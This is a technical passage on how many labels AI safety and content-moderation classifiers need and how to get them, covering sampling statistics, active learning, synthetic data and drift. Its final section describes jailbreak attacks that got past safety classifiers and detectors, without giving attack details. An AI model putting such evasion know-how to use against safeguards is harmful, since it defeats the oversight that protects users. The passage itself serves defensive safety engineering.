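One remedy is to filter in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads all of a model's traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a slower classifier. If a similar probe for self-harm passed on 95% of the harmful prompts, the harmful share would rise from 0.04% of all traffic to about 0.7% of the traffic reaching the second stage.

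The same learned rule is also less useful when harmful texts are rarer. In the Gaussian model, suppose a policy bans only the 0.04% of texts with the highest true scores, and the filter flags the 0.04% with the highest learned scores.

| Correlation of learned and true scores | Harmful texts missed, half of texts harmful | Harmful texts missed, 0.04% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 20% |
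| 0.999 | 1.4% | 6% |

Once errors are small, the filter misses about 4.5 times as large a share of the rare harm. The slope of the learning curve is the same in both columns, but with a rate exponent of 0.23, cutting the miss rate by a factor of 4.5 takes nearly 700 times as many labels. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the classifier learns the score equally well in both cases, when almost every label in a random sample of a rare harm is an easy "harmless".

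### Labels for the test set

Measuring a false-positive rate requires little labelling. Suppose the team runs its self-harm filter on 100,000 random prompts, and it flags about 100 harmless prompts and 36 of the 40 harmful ones. Reviewers need to read only those 136, because almost all the others are harmless. The count of 100 has a standard error of 10, so the estimated false-positive rate is 0.1%, give or take 0.01 percentage points.

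Showing that a filter's false-positive rate is very low takes a large sample of harmless texts. If the filter raises no false alarms on m harmless texts, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/m. With no false alarms on 3,000 texts, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that Anthropic's filter against chemical-weapons requests raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues ran a later system in the background on a month of live traffic from December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, which would be two or three conversations in 5,000. The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so it is not quite a false-positive rate.

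Measuring recall takes many more labels, because the harmful texts the filter missed are mixed in with everything else it passed. Measuring a recall of 90% with a standard error of 3 points takes 100 harmful texts. Finding that many self-harm texts means labelling about 250,000 random prompts.

Reviewers can save work by starting with the highest-scoring texts, but they still need a large random sample to show that few harmful texts remain among the rest. A million prompts should contain about 400 that involve self-harm. Suppose reviewers read the 10,000 with the highest scores, then 3,000 chosen at random from the rest, and find nothing harmful in the second group. With m = 3,000, the upper limit of 3/m still allows 990 harmful prompts among the remaining 990,000, more than twice the number expected in the whole million. To show that fewer than 40 remain, the reviewers would have to read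 about 74,000 random prompts without finding a harmful one.

Most teams measure recall on a collection of known harmful texts, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the result as recall on real traffic. Markov and colleagues validated their classifier on about 5,500 production prompts. A random set of that size would contain about two cases of self-harm and one threat, so the scores for those categories are informative only if the set had a higher share of them than ordinary traffic.

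Rarity distorts checks on reviewers in the same way, because a reviewer who marks everything harmless agrees with the auditor almost every time. For each category, Markov and colleagues therefore audited ten texts that reviewers had marked as harmful and ten that the model rated as probably harmful, and calculated an F1 score from these texts.

### Choosing which texts to label

In active learning, the current classifier's output helps determine which texts reviewers label next. Markov and colleagues selected some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. They started with 6,000 labelled public examples, then ran three rounds in which the classifier scored 500,000 production prompts and reviewers labelled about 2,000 of them.

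About 40% of the chosen prompts broke a rule, compared with 3.4% of random ones. Over the three rounds, this comes to roughly 110 cases of self-harm instead of five, and 40 threats instead of two. The classifier also improved more in every category when trained on the chosen prompts than on random ones.

Labels chosen this way do not follow the learning curve for random labels. In the earlier example of finding a threshold on a single feature, ten thousand random labels locate the threshold to within about one ten-thousandth of the range. If reviewers label the text in the middle of the remaining gap each time, every label halves the gap, and 14 labels are enough. The error falls exponentially instead of as a power law. Real policies depend on many features, so savings on that scale are unlikely, but a slope fitted to a random pilot no longer predicts how much the next label will reduce the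 error. The capacity and source exponents have the same problem, because the eigenfeatures of a hand-picked set differ from those of ordinary traffic.

Active learning also gives reviewers the texts they find hardest to label. Under boundary noise with σ²/ρ = 0.1, 9.7% of labels on randomly chosen texts are wrong, compared with half of the labels on texts at the boundary. Active learning therefore depends on careful reviewers, and the Google experiment supports this.

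Krause and Chang first have a language model label a large set of ads from a written description of the policy. They cluster the flagged ads and the harmless ads separately, then look for overlaps between the two kinds of cluster. From these overlaps, they send experts pairs of near neighbours with opposite labels, giving priority to pairs that cover more of the space. They randomly assign roughly 60% of the expert labels to fine-tuning and the rest to evaluation, and repeat the process until the model stops improving.

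The test used two tasks and two small Gemini models. The comparison models learned from about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Expert labels for training | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts | 3.25B model, crowd labels | 3.25B model, expert labels |
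|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 400–450 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 250 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

A few hundred labels clearly beat 100,000 here, but the experiment changed both the choice of ads and the quality of the labels. Expert labels on a few hundred randomly chosen ads would have separated the two effects, but Krause and Chang report no such test. The crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41 on the two tasks, so a model that copied the crowd perfectly would have done little better than the curated model. Krause and Chang say that curation is reliably better only when kappa among the experts is above 0.8, though it was also better on the harder task, where kappa was 0.78.

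The savings are also smaller than the title suggests. The experiments used 220 to 400 times fewer labels, and the figure of 10,000 refers to larger production models, for which the post gives no detailed results. The 1.8-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 0.24 to 0.25 on the easier task and stayed at 0.13 on the harder one. On the easier task it did at least as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000, which is still a saving, but neither set made it a good classifier.

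The evaluation set also consisted of hard pairs, so these scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary ads. A team that selects its training texts actively, or keeps only those its model labels inconsistently, still needs a randomly sampled test set.

### Using unlabelled texts

Semi-supervised training uses unlabelled texts, which cost almost nothing. In the basic version, the classifier predicts a label for an unlabelled text. If its confidence is high, it is then trained to give the same label to a reworded copy.

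*Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea, 2025) tests several versions of semi-supervised learning on a small language model of about 180 million parameters. The experiments used 200 or 2,000 labelled prompts from WildGuardMix and treated the rest of its 77,000 training prompts as unlabelled. Other language models reworded the texts while keeping any harmful intent.

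| Labels | F1, labelled texts only | F1, with unlabelled texts | F1 on OpenAI Moderation, labelled only | F1 on OpenAI Moderation, with unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.531 | 0.589 |
| 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.659 | 0.585 |
| 77,000 | 0.870 | – | – | – |

On prompts from the same source, 200 labels plus the unlabelled texts worked about as well as 700 labels alone, based on interpolation along the ordinary curve. With 2,000 labels, the model scored almost as well as with all 77,000. On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, however, the same method lowered F1 from 0.659 to 0.585. Dinută and colleagues suggest this happened because the model was too small to generalise well and all the unlabelled texts came from one source. A team can easily address the second possible cause by using unlabelled texts from its own traffic.

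### Synthetic examples and near-copies

A language model can write a hundred thousand labelled examples in an afternoon, but they are not a hundred thousand independent labels. Suppose a team starts from S seed texts and generates m variants of each. Statisticians who survey people in clusters use a correction that applies roughly here as well:

effective labels = Sm/(1 + (m−1)c),

where c measures how similar the information in two variants of the same seed is, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 seeds, 50 variants of each and c = 0.5, the 50,000 texts count as about 2,000. Even an unlimited number of variants would never count as more than S/c, which is also 2,000. A learning curve plotted against the number of texts would flatten early, and the team might wrongly blame the classifier. If variants of one seed end up in both the training and the test set, the curve has the opposite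 fault and looks too good.

Google uses the same redundancy to save money when reviewing ads. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups similar ads into clusters, has a language model review one ad from each, and applies the decision to the rest of its cluster.

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers almost entirely on synthetic data. They wrote a list of rules, which they call a constitution, describing harmful and harmless content, and had a model generate prompts and replies for each rule. They then created more examples by translating, paraphrasing and otherwise transforming the originals. At a fixed false-positive rate, the classifiers caught more attacks with larger training sets, and generally also with more kinds of transformation. They did not fit a power law to either trend.

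Adding examples generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already included a pool of ordinary harmless texts. This makes sense under a false-positive limit. If the classifier confuses chemistry homework with weapons work, the team has to raise its threshold until the homework passes, which also lets some of the weapons work through.

Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, trained a linear probe on only about a quarter of their dataset, because adding more examples did not improve it. The probe may have reached its lowest achievable error, whereas the models that Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned could still adjust their features. The extra examples may also have been too similar to the earlier ones. The first explanation would call for a better classifier, and the second for new seeds. Averaging the probe's score with that of a small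 fine-tuned classifier did help, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

Synthetic labels can also be wrong. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) rewarded a text generator for producing examples that their classifier found difficult. The generator soon learned to produce mislabelled examples, which are difficult for any classifier. In another experiment, 10,000 generated examples raised the area under the precision–recall curve on one benchmark from 0.74 to 0.78 but lowered F1 from 0.69 to 0.57. The larger area means that the classifier ranked the texts better, so the drop in F1 was probably due to the classification threshold.

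Markov and colleagues compared three sources of labels. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve on production prompts as they added each source to the training set.

| Training set | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| … plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| … plus 60,000 labelled production prompts | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

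The production prompts helped far more than the synthetic ones, despite being fewer. For graphic violence, the synthetic examples made the classifier worse. In a separate test, adding a set of uncurated synthetic texts twice the size of the existing training set also lowered performance. Synthetic data were most useful at the start, when the team had no examples of self-harm to train the first classifier on.

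Unlabelled production prompts partly made up for the lack of labelled ones. Markov and colleagues used them to train the classifier to rely on features that looked alike in public and production texts. With public labels only, this raised the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28. Once they had labelled production prompts, the same training added only 0.01.

### When the inputs change

A learning curve describes error on the kind of texts the team has already collected. Suppose a fraction s of future traffic is of a new kind, on which the classifier has error E_new. The total error is then

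(1−s)·E(n) + s·E_new,

and more labels of the old kind reduce only the first term. If a team halves its error from 6% to 3% while 10% of its traffic shifts to texts that the classifier gets right half the time, the total error rises to 7.7%. In the earlier max-margin example, a halving took 20 times as many labels.

In kernel terms, a feature that hardly varied in the training data can vary widely in new data. The classifier never had enough labels to learn that feature's weight, and the old test set would not reveal the problem.

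The harmless texts can change as well as the harmful ones. The filter that raised refusals by 0.38 points on general traffic blocked 3.4% of chemistry-related WildChat conversations, in addition to those the model itself refused. It also blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level. A company that moved this filter from a general chatbot to a chemistry tutor would block a larger share of harmless questions, even if the filter and the policy stayed the same.

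When the policy changes, old labels may be wrong under the new rule, and Krause and Chang note that in the worst case the team has to retrain on a completely new dataset. A small, well-chosen training set helps here because experts can relabel 400 texts in a few days.

Users who want to get past the filter are a harder problem, because they look for the texts it gets wrong. An average over random texts is a poor guide to how long they will have to search. Cunningham and colleagues found that two new kinds of attack got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which judged the prompt and the reply separately. They responded by having one classifier read both together. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. These counts are so small that the difference could easily be chance, but the new design does give the classifier information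 that more labels could not have supplied.

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining on the true labels also gave 0.3%, so human labels after the first month did not reduce the miss rate further.

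This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, and several variations on the method did worse.

| Variation | False-positive rate | Jailbreaks caught, self-labelled | Jailbreaks caught, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month labelled, weekly retraining | 1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| The same, with a small classifier on a frozen model | 1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| The same, keeping only the most uncertain half of the data | 1% | 97.8% | – |
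| First week labelled, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| First week labelled, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.6% | 99.8% |

The second row is relevant to probes because its classifier also reads a frozen model. With true labels, this classifier was the best in the comparison, but with its own labels it did worse than if it had never retrained (96.4%). The third row is the reverse of active learning. The texts a classifier is uncertain about are the most useful to send to an expert, but it is also most likely to mislabel them, so training on its own labels for them reinforces its mistakes.

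The main result probably overstates how well self-labelling works. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were made by combining 76 templates with different harmful requests, and templates that were more popular on a website were sampled more often. Many of each week's jailbreaks were therefore near-copies of ones the detector had already seen. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. They tested two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data. Of the attacks that drew harmful replies, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14%, while a second monitor, which classified prompts by their effect on a language model instead of their wording, caught 51% and 79%.

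A team that relies on self-labelling still needs some fresh human labels for testing, because self-labelling cannot reveal its own failures. A hundred recent jailbreaks would be enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5%, since the detector would miss about five of them instead of none. The team would need to sample about 36,000 random prompts to find a hundred jailbreaks at the rate Piet and colleagues found in WildChat.
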